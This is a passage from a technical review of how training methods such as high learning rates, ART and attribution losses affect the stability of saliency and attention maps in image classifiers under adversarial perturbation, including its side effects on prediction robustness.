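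The spreads are larger than most of the averages. Since a distance can't be negative, this suggests that most maps hardly changed while a few changed a great deal. With 500 images per network, the fall from 0.61 to 0.10 is far too large to be due to the choice of images, but the difference between 0.10 and 0.11 is not meaningful.

Replacing ReLU with a smooth activation after training made the ResNet-50's maps perfectly stable but left it with 10% accuracy, which is chance level for ten classes. There was little to gain on the vision transformer, because its gradient maps were already about as stable as the best ResNet-50 maps. Results differed for maps based on attention weights.

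### Why a high learning rate might help

In a network with a single weight $\theta$ and the loss $\tfrac12 h\theta^2$, where $h$ is the curvature, each update of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $\theta$ by $1-\eta h$. The weight moves towards the minimum only if $h<2/\eta$. With $\eta=0.1$, each update multiplies the weight by −0.5 if $h=15$, so it shrinks, and by −2 if $h=30$, so training diverges. A high learning rate therefore prevents gradient descent from converging to sharply curved minima. Mehrpanah and colleagues build on a more general result, which limits the total curvature with respect to all the weights to about $2/\eta$.

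Attribution maps depend on curvature with respect to the input, so the argument needs a link between the two. The first layer of a network multiplies the input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$. Let $g$ be the gradient of a class score $S$ with respect to the result, $Wx$. The gradient with respect to the weights has length $\|g\|\,\|x\|$, and the gradient with respect to the input has length at most $\|W\|\,\|g\|$. It follows that

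$$\|\nabla_x S\| \le \frac{\|W\|}{\|x\|}\,\|\nabla_W S\|.$$

If small changes to a network's weights barely affect its output, small changes to its input barely affect it either, provided that $\|W\|$ isn't too large. The full result covers every layer and bounds the main part of the input curvature by $2/(c\,\eta)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $c$ combines the ratios for the individual layers. Doubling the learning rate halves this bound if $c$ stays the same.

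Mehrpanah and colleagues assume that training is close to convergence and that $c$ doesn't fall as the learning rate rises. They checked the second assumption only on a three-layer network trained on MNIST. Their theory also doesn't cover optimizers that adapt the learning rate to each weight, such as Adam, which Chen and colleagues used on the greyscale datasets.

The proof also has a gap, because reducing the upper bound on the curvature doesn't guarantee lower curvature. If the bound falls from 20 to 10 but the curvature goes from 15 below the bound to 2 below it, the curvature rises from 5 to 8. The proof assumes that this distance shrinks as the learning rate rises, which by itself would raise the curvature. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

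### How far to trust the comparison

The ordinary network may have been an unusually weak baseline. Mehrpanah and colleagues gave it a conservative learning rate because several competing methods diverged at higher ones. The high rate also raised accuracy by six points on both architectures, so a developer who tuned the learning rate for accuracy alone might have chosen it anyway. The developer would then get the stability with no added compute or loss of accuracy, but the gain over normal practice would be smaller than it appears in the table. The comparison also doesn't show what the explicit penalty would achieve at a higher learning rate.

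The attack may have been too weak. It ran for only 10 iterations, within a Euclidean distance of 1 on images scaled to a standard deviation of 1. If a change of that size is spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour image, each value changes by about 0.003 standard deviations, dozens of times less than a limit of 8/255 per value allows.

A further test with random perturbations adds to this doubt. The high-rate ResNet-50 had a sensitivity of 0.15 in this test, compared with 0.10 under attack. An attack that finds the worst perturbation must do at least as much damage as random noise of the same size. Unless the noise was larger, the attack missed more damaging perturbations, and the figure of 0.10 is too low. Under random noise, the high learning rate reduced sensitivity only from 0.23 to 0.15, a much smaller reduction than under attack. The explicit penalty also gave 0.15.

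The explicit penalty in the experiments by Mehrpanah and colleagues is on the input Jacobian, although they call it curvature regularization. It penalizes the squared length of the input gradient of the correct class's log-probability. This is essentially the input-gradient regularization of 1992, the crudest special case of Robust Attribution Regularization. They didn't test IG-NORM, ART or the losses based on cosine similarity or correlation. A high learning rate may therefore replace a penalty on the input gradient and take less compute, but no one has shown that it can replace a dedicated attribution loss.

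### The largest networks and datasets so far

Singh and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 from scratch, but only on images of up to 128 by 128 pixels. For the bird photographs in CUB-200, they fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. The largest image datasets used with attribution losses have been subsets of ImageNet. Ivankay and colleagues used Restricted ImageNet, and Joo and colleagues used a 100-class subset. The largest text classifier was a RoBERTa network with 125 million parameters, trained with FAR-IG.

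Evidence from the full ImageNet dataset is less direct. Kamath and colleagues compared ordinary and PGD-trained networks on it, without an attribution loss. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* used a pre-trained ResNet-50 and smoothed its maps by averaging gradients over many slightly altered copies of each image. This avoids retraining, but every map requires more computation. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained all their networks from scratch and left the full ImageNet dataset and pre-trained transformers to future work.

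## Whether the stability carries over to other attribution methods

A training loss usually stabilizes one kind of attribution map, such as the input gradient or IG, but users may want another kind. Whether that other kind is also stable depends largely on the inputs at which the attribution method evaluates the network. The input gradient uses only the network's slope at the image itself. IG averages slopes over darker copies of the image, and some other methods run the network on copies with parts hidden. A loss that smooths the network near its training images may leave it rough at those other inputs.

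### From the input gradient to integrated gradients and back

Write $g$ for the input gradient of the class score. With a black baseline, $\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=x_i\int_0^1 g_i(\alpha x)\,d\alpha$, and a perturbation $\delta$ changes this by

$$x_i\int_0^1\big[g_i(\alpha x+\alpha\delta)-g_i(\alpha x)\big]\,d\alpha \;+\; \delta_i\int_0^1 g_i(\alpha x+\alpha\delta)\,d\alpha.$$

The first term is the pixel's value times the average change in its gradient along the path. The second is at most $\epsilon$ times the average size of the gradient, so it is small unless the network is very steep. So if the gradient is stable at every point of the path, the IG map is stable too.

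Training on the input gradient covers little of that path. The point $\alpha x$ differs from the image by $1-\alpha$ times each pixel's value. If the brightest pixel has a value of 1, only the last 3% of the path lies within a budget of 8/255, and the last 30% lies within the MNIST budget of 0.3. The rest of the path consists of darkened images that the loss did not cover.

Stability may still extend to other attribution methods, such as integrated gradients (IG). In a ReLU network without bias terms, darkening an image doesn't change which units are active, so the gradient is the same along the whole path from a black image to the input. IG then equals each pixel's value times its gradient, which is called input × gradient. Wang and Kong rely on this fact in their analysis of neuron activations. But most networks have bias terms, which can make the gradient vary along the path.

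Stable IG does not imply a stable gradient either. The function $f(x)=x+\sin(100x)/100$ has a slope of $1+\cos(100x)$, which is 2 at $x=1.005$ and 0 at $x=1.037$. By completeness, the IG attribution from a baseline of zero is $f(x)-f(0)$, which rises by only 3% between these points, from 1.005 to 1.037. Suppose a second feature contributes $1.5x_2$, with $x_2=1$. The same shift in $x$ changes the gradient from (2, 1.5) to (0, 1.5), so the first feature falls from first to second. The IG map changes from (1.005, 1.5) to (1.037, 1.5) and keeps its order. A loss on IG constrains the average gradient along the path, so the gradient at the input can still change rapidly.

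### Tests on gradient-based maps

ART trains the input gradient, and its main tests were on IG. Singh and colleagues also attacked input gradient and GradSHAP maps on CIFAR-10. GradSHAP averages gradients at random points between the image and randomly chosen reference images, then multiplies the average by the difference between the image and the references.

| Map | Top-k intersection, ordinary | Top-k intersection, ART | Kendall's tau, ordinary | Kendall's tau, ART |
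|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 40.25% | 92.90% | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Input gradient | 13.72% | 76.07% | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| GradSHAP | 4.5% | 48.31% | 0.17 | 0.62 |

ART made all three maps much more stable. Of the top pixels that the ordinary network lost under attack, ART kept 88% for IG, 72% for the input gradient and 46% for GradSHAP. More than half of GradSHAP's top pixels still changed. IG ended up the most stable even though ART trains a different map, probably because IG's averaging smooths out some of the remaining variation.

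Singh and colleagues report that ART also produced more stable input-gradient and GradSHAP maps than PGD training did. Since PGD training alone produced 55% of ART's gain on IG, some of ART's gain on the other two maps probably comes from training on perturbed images rather than the alignment loss.

The gain in map accuracy also varies by attribution method. In the test on flower photographs, ART raised the share of images with both a correct class and a well-placed region by 27 points over ordinary training when the region came from IG. With input-gradient maps, the share rose by only 7 points, from 24% to 32%.

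Wang and Kong attacked only IG maps, but they trained some of their networks with methods that never compute IG. Smooth Surface Regularization, which penalizes curvature at the clean image, kept 38.77% of the top pixels on MNIST, 60.40% on Fashion-MNIST and 71.20% on CIFAR-10. That was 7, 18 and 24 points more than with ordinary training, and Kendall's tau also improved on all three datasets. So flattening the gradient near the data helped IG. AdvAAT, which trains the IG map itself, kept 13 points more than the curvature penalty on each greyscale dataset but only one point more on CIFAR-10.

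ART transferred less well in the same tests. Its top-k intersection for IG was below that of ordinary training by 2 points on MNIST and 11 on Fashion-MNIST, although Kendall's tau was slightly higher on both. The cause is probably the many black pixels, which give ART's loss little signal. It can't be the short reach of the budget, because the budget of 0.3 covers much more of the path than the one for CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, ART and the curvature penalty both kept about as many top pixels as PGD training did. This shows that stability carries over to IG, but not that a loss on the gradient makes IG more stable than adversarial training does.

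The best evidence on whether stability carries over from IG to the input gradient comes from the experiment on initial weights by Ivankay and colleagues, who attacked input-gradient maps. AAT trains networks to have stable IG maps, and on MNIST it had kept 24 points more of the top pixels of those maps than PGD training. On input-gradient maps, the AAT networks varied less than the PGD-trained ones, but the best PGD-trained network matched the best AAT network in top-k intersection and had a higher tau. This fits the sine example, in which IG is stable and the gradient isn't.

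### Six gradient-based methods on the same networks

Mehrpanah and colleagues (2026) attacked six kinds of map on each network, including Grad-CAM, DeepLIFT and guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes the gradient back through the ReLU units. Their theory of why a high learning rate helps covers only the plain input gradient, so the other five maps test whether the stability carries over. The table gives the sensitivity of a ResNet-50's maps on Imagenette, where 0 means that the attack didn't change the map's direction. It leaves out the network whose accuracy fell to chance.

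| Training | Input gradient | Input × gradient | IG | Grad-CAM | DeepLIFT | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Smooth activation from the start | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Explicit penalty | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Adversarial training, one-step attack | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
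| Sharpness-aware minimization | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| High learning rate | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The high learning rate lowered the sensitivity of all six maps by half or more. Mehrpanah and colleagues also report that the sensitivities of different methods are highly correlated, but the IG column shows exceptions. Sharpness-aware minimization halved the sensitivity of the input gradient but raised that of IG from 0.10 to 0.16. The explicit penalty, which acts on the gradient at the training images, cut the input gradient's sensitivity by 82% but IG's by only 20%. This would be expected if the penalty smooths the network near the training images but not along most of the path that IG integrates over. Adversarial training reduced the input gradient's sensitivity less than the penalty did, but reduced IG's more.

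Smaller networks gave less consistent results. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the high learning rate lowered the input gradient's sensitivity from 0.35 to 0.24 but raised IG's from 0.11 to 0.14 and DeepLIFT's from 0.06 to 0.13. With a ResNet-34 on STL-10, a dataset with few labelled images, it made guided backpropagation less stable and the other five maps more stable. Across the three networks, the high learning rate improved 15 of 18 results. One-step adversarial training improved 16, including all three for IG, and worsened only one, by 0.01. Adversarial training therefore looks at least as safe a choice for someone who doesn't know which map users will want, though it takes more compute.

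The earlier doubt about the strength of this attack also applies to IG and input × gradient. On the ordinary ResNet-50, random noise gave IG a sensitivity of 0.20 and input × gradient 0.25, about twice the values in the table. The attack took 10 steps of size 0.01. If that size is a Euclidean length, the steps could cover at most a tenth of the permitted radius, which would explain the weak results. A stronger attack could change which training method looks best.

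The high learning rate also made IG more stable under random noise, reducing its sensitivity from 0.20 to 0.11. But sensitivity rose from 0.01 to 0.05 for Grad-CAM and from 0.07 to 0.11 for guided backpropagation, although both methods had improved under attack. Grad-CAM depends on the activations and gradients of a late layer, and bounding the gradient with respect to the pixels doesn't directly limit either.

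### Why attention maps behave differently

A vision transformer divides an image into patches, and each of its attention layers calculates how much weight every patch gives to every other. Many users read these weights as an attribution map. In the standard design, a softmax function makes the weights positive and forces them to sum to 1.

Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that the stability of such a map depends on entropy rather than on curvature. For weights $a_1,\dots,a_T$, the entropy is

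$$\mathrm{Ent}(a) = -\sum_j a_j\log a_j.$$

The entropy of a layer's weights over the $T$ patches is 0 if one patch has all the weight and reaches its maximum, $\log T$, if all patches have the same weight. If the entropy can't fall below some minimum, whatever the input, then a higher minimum means that the weights before and after an attack must both be closer to the uniform distribution, and therefore to each other. If the minimum is $\log T$, the weights are always uniform and the map can't change.

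For the second half of the argument, Mehrpanah and colleagues observe that a higher learning rate makes the layer's weight matrices larger, and they use an earlier theorem showing that the minimum entropy falls roughly exponentially as these matrices grow. For example, if two patches have scores of 1 and 0, softmax gives them weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Tripling the scores gives weights of 0.95 and 0.05. A perturbation that swaps the two scores changes the weights by a Euclidean distance of 0.65 in the first case and 1.28 in the second. The training that makes gradient maps more stable can therefore allow an attack to change the attention map more.

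In a vision transformer, raising the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.45 lowered the average entropy from 5.3 in every layer to between 4.0 and 4.9. The same transformer can still have stable gradients. According to Mehrpanah and colleagues, the gradient combines the effects of all layers, so restraining the last one can keep the whole gradient stable. An attention map comes from individual layers or a sum over them, so a collapse in any one layer shows up in it.

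The argument gives only an upper bound on the damage, because it assumes that the attacker can reach any weights with a permitted entropy and leaves out the perturbation budget. A layer with a low minimum entropy could still have stable maps if small changes to the image barely change its scores. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out that flatter networks have steadier attention, but only experiments can show how often they do.

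### Tests on attention maps, with and without softmax

Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced softmax attention with kernel attention to test whether normalization is the obstacle. Kernel attention passes the queries and keys, the quantities that softmax attention compares, through the GELU function and multiplies the results. The weights no longer have to sum to 1, so the entropy argument doesn't apply.

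They attacked five kinds of attention map. The simplest shows the final layer's attention weights, and the second averages these weights over all layers. Rollout and flow trace the weights through successive layers back to the image. The fifth combines the weights with gradients. Each cell below gives the sensitivity with ordinary training, then with the high learning rate.

| Dataset | Attention | Final layer | Layer average | Rollout | Flow | With gradients |
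|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | Softmax | 0.14 → 0.14 | 0.03 → 0.11 | 0.12 → 0.35 | 0.19 → 0.40 | 0.03 → 0.04 |
| Imagenette | Kernel | 0.47 → 0.33 | 0.09 → 0.09 | 0.29 → 0.17 | 0.17 → 0.15 | 0.73 → 1.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | Softmax | 0.91 → 0.00 | 0.59 → 0.34 | 0.70 → 0.77 | 0.80 → 0.80 | 1.01 → 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10 | Kernel | 0.52 → 0.25 | 0.29 → 0.18 | 0.85 → 0.74 | 0.36 → 0.26 | 1.14 → 1.22 |
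| STL-10 | Softmax | 0.23 → 0.31 | 0.15 → 0.17 | 0.41 → 0.44 | 0.45 → 0.47 | 0.44 → 0.47 |
| STL-10 | Kernel | 0.04 → 0.01 | 0.03 → 0.08 | 0.12 → 0.61 | 0.08 → 0.10 | 0.69 → 1.22 |

With softmax, the high learning rate improved only 3 of the 15 results. On Imagenette, it made rollout maps almost three times as sensitive and layer averages more than three times as sensitive. The explicit penalty on the input gradient did similar harm, raising the sensitivity of the final layer's map to 0.23 and that of rollout to 0.30. These results support the claim that methods for gradient maps often fail on attention maps.

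Adversarial training is an exception. On Imagenette with softmax, it lowered the sensitivity of four of the five maps, for instance from 0.14 to 0.10 for the final layer, and left the fifth unchanged. Mehrpanah and colleagues attribute this to higher entropy, but the average entropy rose only from 5.26 to 5.27, the highest possible value. The ordinary network already gave almost the same weight to every patch, so its attention maps were stable partly because they barely distinguished the patches that mattered from the rest.

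Raising the softmax temperature, which evens out the weights, would have the same drawback. It makes attention maps harder to attack but also more diffuse, and it can lower accuracy if applied after training. An attention map that becomes less stable under a high learning rate may therefore also become more informative, and the sensitivity figures alone can't separate the two changes.

The CIFAR-10 results are hard to reconcile with the entropy explanation. The high learning rate made three of the five softmax maps more stable, and the final layer's sensitivity fell from 0.91 to 0.00, yet average entropy stayed at 4.1588, almost its maximum, with both kinds of training. But the theorem uses the lowest entropy that an attack can produce, which is hard to infer from an average. The gains in stability also occurred without kernel attention, which Mehrpanah and colleagues call a necessary condition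 for robustness to transfer.

Stability carried over more with kernel attention, where 8 of 15 results improved, seven of them on Imagenette and CIFAR-10. On STL-10, four of the five maps became less stable, which Mehrpanah and colleagues attribute to the shortage of training data. The map that combines attention with gradients became less stable on all three datasets. On Imagenette its sensitivity rose from 0.73 to 1.01, so an attack turned it by about 61° instead of 43°.

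On Imagenette, the ordinary kernel network was much easier to attack than the softmax one on most maps, so improving on it is also weak evidence of stability. Even with the high learning rate, four of the kernel network's five maps were less stable than those of an ordinary softmax network. The published table labels the softmax network as ViT-Tiny and the kernel network as the much larger ViT-B/16, but its caption says that both are ViT-B/16. If the labels are right, the difference in size may explain part of the gap in stability.

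Kernel attention has practical limits too. Mehrpanah and colleagues saw the gains only with GELU and can't yet explain why softplus, a very similar function, doesn't produce them. Developers also can't reuse weights from a pre-trained softmax transformer if they change the attention mechanism. Mehrpanah and colleagues present kernel attention as a controlled test of the role of normalization, not as a finished remedy.

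### Methods that hide parts of the input

Occlusion, LIME and KernelSHAP use only the network's outputs. Occlusion hides one part of the image at a time and records how far the class score falls. LIME hides random combinations of parts and fits a linear model that predicts the score based on which parts are visible. The linear model's coefficients form the map. KernelSHAP works in the same way but weights the combinations so that the coefficients approximate Shapley values. A part's Shapley value is its average contribution to the score over all orders in which the parts could appear.

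For these methods, stable outputs matter more directly than stable gradients. Write $x_{\setminus i}$ for the image with part $i$ hidden. The occlusion score of part $i$ is $F(x)-F(x_{\setminus i})$, so the gap between two parts is

$$\big[F(x)-F(x_{\setminus i})\big]-\big[F(x)-F(x_{\setminus j})\big] = F(x_{\setminus j})-F(x_{\setminus i}).$$

The output for the full image cancels when one part's occlusion score is subtracted from another's, so the gap between them depends only on the outputs for the two masked images. If a perturbation can change each of those outputs by at most 0.05, the gap can shrink by at most 0.10, and two parts with scores of 0.30 and 0.15 must keep their order. Training that stabilizes a network's outputs on whole photographs doesn't guarantee stable outputs on photographs with black squares in them, so an attack could still reorder the map by changing the outputs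 on masked copies while leaving the prediction for the full image steady.

A similar bound applies to LIME and KernelSHAP. If both maps use the same set of masks, each coefficient is a fixed weighted sum of the outputs on the masked copies. If no output changes by more than $\eta$, each coefficient changes by at most $\eta$ times the sum of the absolute values of its weights.

By completeness, the occlusion score of a part equals the total IG attribution of its pixels when the baseline is the image with that part hidden. A network with stable gradients all along the path from that baseline to the image would therefore also have stable occlusion scores. For a single faint pixel, the path may lie within the perturbation budget used in training, but for a large bright patch most of it lies outside.

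The experiments in this section do not test these predictions. All eleven attribution methods that Mehrpanah and colleagues attacked use gradients or attention weights, and Wang and Kong attacked only IG. Like KernelSHAP, GradSHAP estimates Shapley values, but it uses gradients, so ART's result with it is weak evidence about KernelSHAP. Ivankay and colleagues designed their general objective to cover any smooth attribution method, including ones that don't use gradients, but both losses they built from it use IG.

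A direct test would have to separate the effect of the attack from the randomness of the method. LIME draws new masks on each run, and KernelSHAP usually does too, so two runs on the same clean image can give different maps. If two such runs share 80% of their top features, and a run on an attacked image shares 70% with the first, then the attack accounts for only about 10 points of the 30-point loss. Using the same masks for both images removes this source of error, and repeated runs on the clean image show how large it is.

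Training for stability under perturbation doesn't aim to reduce this random variation. The user can reduce it without changing the network by drawing more masks, and using four times as many roughly halves it. Occlusion has no such variation because it hides the same parts every time, but GradSHAP does because it draws its reference images and path points at random. Unless the clean and attacked maps share those draws, part of the disagreement that remained after ART training comes from sampling rather than the attack.

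## Prediction robustness gained as a side effect

Networks trained for stable attribution maps often resist adversarial examples better than ordinary networks. Part of that gain is expected because several of the methods train the classifier on perturbed images. The rest must come from the attribution loss.

### What completeness guarantees

If an attribution method satisfies completeness, as IG does, a limit on how much the map can change is also a limit on how much the output can change. Write $A(x)$ for the map of the correct class's score $S_y$, computed from a fixed baseline. Its entries sum to $S_y(x)$ minus the score at the baseline. Subtracting the sums for $x$ and $x'$ removes the baseline, so

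$$|S_y(x)-S_y(x')| = \Big|\sum_i \big[A_i(x)-A_i(x')\big]\Big| \le \|A(x)-A(x')\|_1.$$

Singh and colleagues use this inequality to connect attribution robustness to prediction robustness. If no perturbation within the budget changes the map by more than 0.2 in 1-norm, none can lower the score by more than 0.2.

An attribution map can change a lot while the score stays the same, and attribution attacks depend on this. The score can stay the same because changes of opposite sign can cancel in a plain sum, such as the one PGD training penalizes.

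The guarantee also requires a small change in 1-norm, which the usual tests don't measure. Suppose a perturbation changes a map from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.05, 0.03, 0.02). Kendall's tau and cosine similarity between the two maps are both 1, but the score has fallen from 1 to 0.1, and the model would now predict a class with a score of 0.4. Tests of map stability exclude this case because they include only perturbations that leave the predicted class unchanged.

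The input gradient doesn't satisfy completeness, so the inequality doesn't apply to it. A linear classifier has the same gradient map for every input, yet a small perturbation can still change its prediction. With 3,072 weights of size 0.01, changing every pixel value by 8/255 can move the score by 0.96.

### Alignment and distance to the decision boundary

ART aligns the input gradient with the image, and a different argument links that alignment to robust predictions. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, define robustness at an image as the distance to the nearest decision boundary, meaning the Euclidean length of the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. For a linear classifier that chooses between two classes by the sign of $w^\top x$, this distance is

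$$\rho(x) = \frac{|w^\top x|}{\|w\|} = \|x\|\,|\cos\delta|,$$

where $\delta$ is the angle between the image and $w$, which is also the input gradient. For the image (3, 4), a gradient in the direction (1, 0) puts the boundary at a distance of 3. A gradient in the direction (0.6, 0.8), the same as the image's, puts it at 5, the largest distance possible. Etmann and colleagues call the middle expression the alignment, so in this case alignment and robustness are the same number.

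Real networks have several classes and bias terms, and both weaken the link. Let $g_y$ be the gradient of the predicted class's score, $g$ the gradient of its lead over the nearest competing class, and $\alpha(x)$ the alignment of $g_y$ with the image. Within one linear region of a ReLU network, the lead equals $g^\top x+\beta$, where $\beta$ comes from the bias terms. Estimating the distance $\tilde\rho$ by extending that region in a straight line gives

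$$\tilde\rho(x) \;\le\; \alpha(x) + \|x\|\,\Big\|\frac{g}{\|g\|}-\frac{g_y}{\|g_y\|}\Big\| + \frac{|\beta|}{\|g\|}.$$

If the last two terms are small, a network with distant boundaries must have aligned gradients, which helps explain why adversarially trained networks have gradients that look like the image. ART needs the converse, that aligned gradients imply distant boundaries. The same algebra gives a lower bound, with the two correction terms subtracted from $\alpha(x)$ instead of added, but training for alignment can make those terms large. Adding $\tfrac{c}{2}\|x\|^2$ to every class score, the change that turned gradient maps into copies of the image, raises $\alpha(x)$ towards its maximum without moving any decision boundary.

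Experiments have also varied robustness and measured alignment. Etmann and colleagues made networks more or less robust by changing the weight of a penalty on the input gradient. They trained 16 networks on MNIST and fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with seven penalty weights. Median alignment rose with median distance to the decision boundary on both datasets, although it levelled off on MNIST. For individual images, alignment and distance were highly correlated on MNIST but not visibly correlated on ImageNet.

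The ImageNet result differs from ART more than the medians suggest. The median dot product between image and normalized gradient was about zero, so the gradient pointed away from the image roughly as often as towards it. Alignment is defined using the absolute value of the dot product, and it rose because both positive and negative dot products grew in magnitude. ART instead rewards gradients that point towards the image. Etmann and colleagues suggested a penalty that would raise alignment directly, but warned that part of it also shrinks the gradient, which alone could make predictions more robust.

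### Adversarial accuracy of each loss

The table gives accuracy on images that PGD perturbed to cause misclassification. Chen and colleagues used the same perturbation budget as in training, with 100 iterations on the greyscale datasets and 40 on the colour ones. Singh and colleagues used a budget of 8/255 and 40 iterations.

| Experiments | Dataset | Ordinary | PGD training | IG-NORM | IG-SUM-NORM | ART |
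|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | MNIST | 0.00% | 92.47% | 81.43% | 88.17% | – |
| Chen and colleagues | Fashion-MNIST | 0.01% | 73.01% | 65.95% | 70.26% | – |
| Chen and colleagues | GTSRB | 21.05% | 83.24% | 75.24% | 77.12% | – |
| Chen and colleagues | Flower | 0.00% | 41.91% | 24.26% | 47.06% | – |
| Singh and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 0% | 44.07% | – | – | 37.58% |
| Singh and colleagues | SVHN | 0% | 50.12% | – | – | 43.56% |
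| Singh and colleagues | GTSRB | 19.9% | 87.49% | – | – | 84.66% |
| Singh and colleagues | Flower | 0% | 69.85% | – | – | 33.08% |

Prediction robustness comes closest to being a true side effect in IG-NORM, which computes the classification loss on clean images only. Its MNIST network still classified 81% of the attacked images correctly, compared with none for the ordinary network. But the penalty itself encourages this robustness, because it is never smaller than the change in the loss that an attack causes.

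By contrast, models trained with Ivankay and colleagues' AAT, whose loss lacks that property, lost almost all their accuracy under PGD attacks on most datasets. AAT also uses clean images for classification, but it penalizes only a drop in correlation. Stable rankings alone therefore seem to protect predictions very little.

IG-SUM-NORM is PGD adversarial training with an added penalty, so most of its robustness comes from the adversarial training. Its adversarial accuracy was 3 to 6 points below that of plain PGD training on three datasets and 5 points above it on Flower, a difference of seven images out of 136. Chen and colleagues call the adversarial accuracy of their models comparable to that of PGD training. That description is reasonable for IG-SUM-NORM but too favorable for IG-NORM, which was 7 to 18 points behind PGD training.

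ART also trains the classifier on perturbed images, although it searches for perturbations that cause poor alignment rather than misclassification. The attribution loss probably contributes to robustness too, because adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose with the weight $\lambda$ until about 0.75, and $\lambda$ affects only the outer step, not the search for perturbed images. Adversarial accuracy was 36% to 38% with attribution losses based on cosine distance, but only 17% with Euclidean distance to the image and 15% with a penalty on the change in the gradient. Each of these losses also changes which perturbed images the search finds, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the loss itself from the effect of training on different images.

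On Flower, the network trained with ART classified 45 of the 136 attacked images correctly, while the PGD-trained network classified 95. Yet their IG maps were almost equally stable, with a top-1000 intersection of 80% for ART and 81% for PGD training. Measuring only the stability of the maps would not have revealed that the ART network was much easier to fool.

When Singh and colleagues added the classification loss to ART's search, adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to 52.31%, eight points above PGD training, but the maps lost most of their extra stability. CURE, which penalizes curvature to protect predictions, reached 41.4% against a 20-iteration attack, compared with 37.73% for ART.

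### ART under other attacks and common corruptions

A defence can appear to work because its gradients mislead the attacker. Running PGD for up to 500 iterations barely lowered ART's accuracy on CIFAR-10. SPSA, a gradient-free attack that uses only the network's outputs to estimate how to change the image, left accuracy at 44.7% on 1,000 random test images. If misleading gradients were the main protection, SPSA should have lowered accuracy more than PGD did.

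These results are reassuring, but accuracy under any particular attack is only an upper limit on accuracy under the worst perturbation. Singh and colleagues didn't use AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that later became a common standard for testing defences. Chen and colleagues, whose paper predates AutoAttack, tested predictions only against PGD.

ART did better than PGD training against some perturbations that neither method used in training. With a Euclidean budget of 1.0, ART classified 39.65% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 29.68% for PGD training. Against a spatial attack, which rotates and shifts the image, ART classified 11.13% correctly and PGD training 6.76%. At per-pixel budgets below 4/255, the two methods performed about equally.

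Singh and colleagues also tested 15 kinds of common corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, that are not designed to fool the network. Each number below is an average over five levels of severity, and the last row is the mean over all 15 corruptions.

| CIFAR-10 images | Ordinary | PGD training | ART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.26% | 87.32% | 89.84% |
| Gaussian noise | 49.16% | 83.32% | 85.44% |
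| Glass blur | 53.84% | 81.27% | 81.70% |
| JPEG compression | 79.76% | 85.56% | 87.89% |
| Fog | 91.6% | 68.81% | 71.04% |
| Low contrast | 87.63% | 57.86% | 56.69% |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 75.1% | 79.9% | 82.3% |

ART beat PGD training on every corruption except contrast. Its average lead was 2.3 points, about the same as its 2.5-point lead on clean images, so ART seems to be more accurate in general rather than better at handling corruption. Compared with ordinary training, both methods greatly improved accuracy on noisy images but considerably reduced it on foggy and low-contrast ones.

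The same explanation fits the transfer attack, in which the attacker perturbs images to fool one network and shows them to another. On images made to fool the ordinary network, ART scored 88.45% and PGD training 86.44%. Singh and colleagues count this as higher robustness, but ART lost 1.4 points relative to its accuracy on clean images, while PGD training lost only 0.9.

### Adding a cosine loss to an existing defence

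Wang and Kong always combine IGR with a defence of predictions, so a side effect would improve on the results of that defence alone. The table gives adversarial accuracy under PGD with 20 iterations and under CW, an attack that directly targets the gap between class scores. The budget was 0.3 on the greyscale datasets and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | Defence | PGD, alone | PGD, with IGR | CW, alone | CW, with IGR |
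|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | PGD training | 99.25% | 99.32% | 99.24% | 99.32% |
| MNIST | TRADES | 99.21% | 99.26% | 99.19% | 99.24% |
| MNIST | MART | 99.09% | 99.28% | 99.08% | 99.24% |
| Fashion-MNIST | PGD training | 74.69% | 76.79% | 74.65% | 76.31% |
| Fashion-MNIST | TRADES | 75.94% | 76.89% | 75.58% | 76.44% |
| Fashion-MNIST | MART | 77.91% | 79.93% | 77.49% | 79.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD training | 37.56% | 38.21% | 45.28% | 46.70% |
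| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 55.02% | 54.65% | 52.40% | 52.43% |
| CIFAR-10 | MART | 56.05% | 56.47% | 50.99% | 51.11% |

IGR improved 17 of these 18 results. It also improved all nine results for FGSM, a weaker, single-step attack. This consistency suggests a real effect, but the gains are small. None in the table exceeds 2.1 points, and those with TRADES and MART on CIFAR-10 are below half a point. The largest gain, for PGD training on Fashion-MNIST, came with a drop of almost nine points in natural accuracy.

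The MNIST figures are hard to believe. The attacks, with fewer iterations, lowered accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.3 points, whereas Chen and colleagues' 100-iteration attack with the same budget lowered the accuracy of their PGD-trained network by six points. The networks differ, but the shorter attacks may have been too weak. Wang and Kong describe the improvement in prediction robustness as a side effect and leave a rigorous study of it to future work.

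### Whether matching maps are enough

Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020) make the strongest claim for this side effect in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*. They argue that stable maps are sufficient for robust predictions if training compares the maps of two classes, the correct one and the one the attacker wants.

Their argument extends the completeness bound. Suppose the network assigns the clean image $x$ to class $y$ and the perturbed image $x'$ to class $j$. Then $S_j(x')$ is at least as large as $S_y(x')$, so

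$$\begin{aligned}
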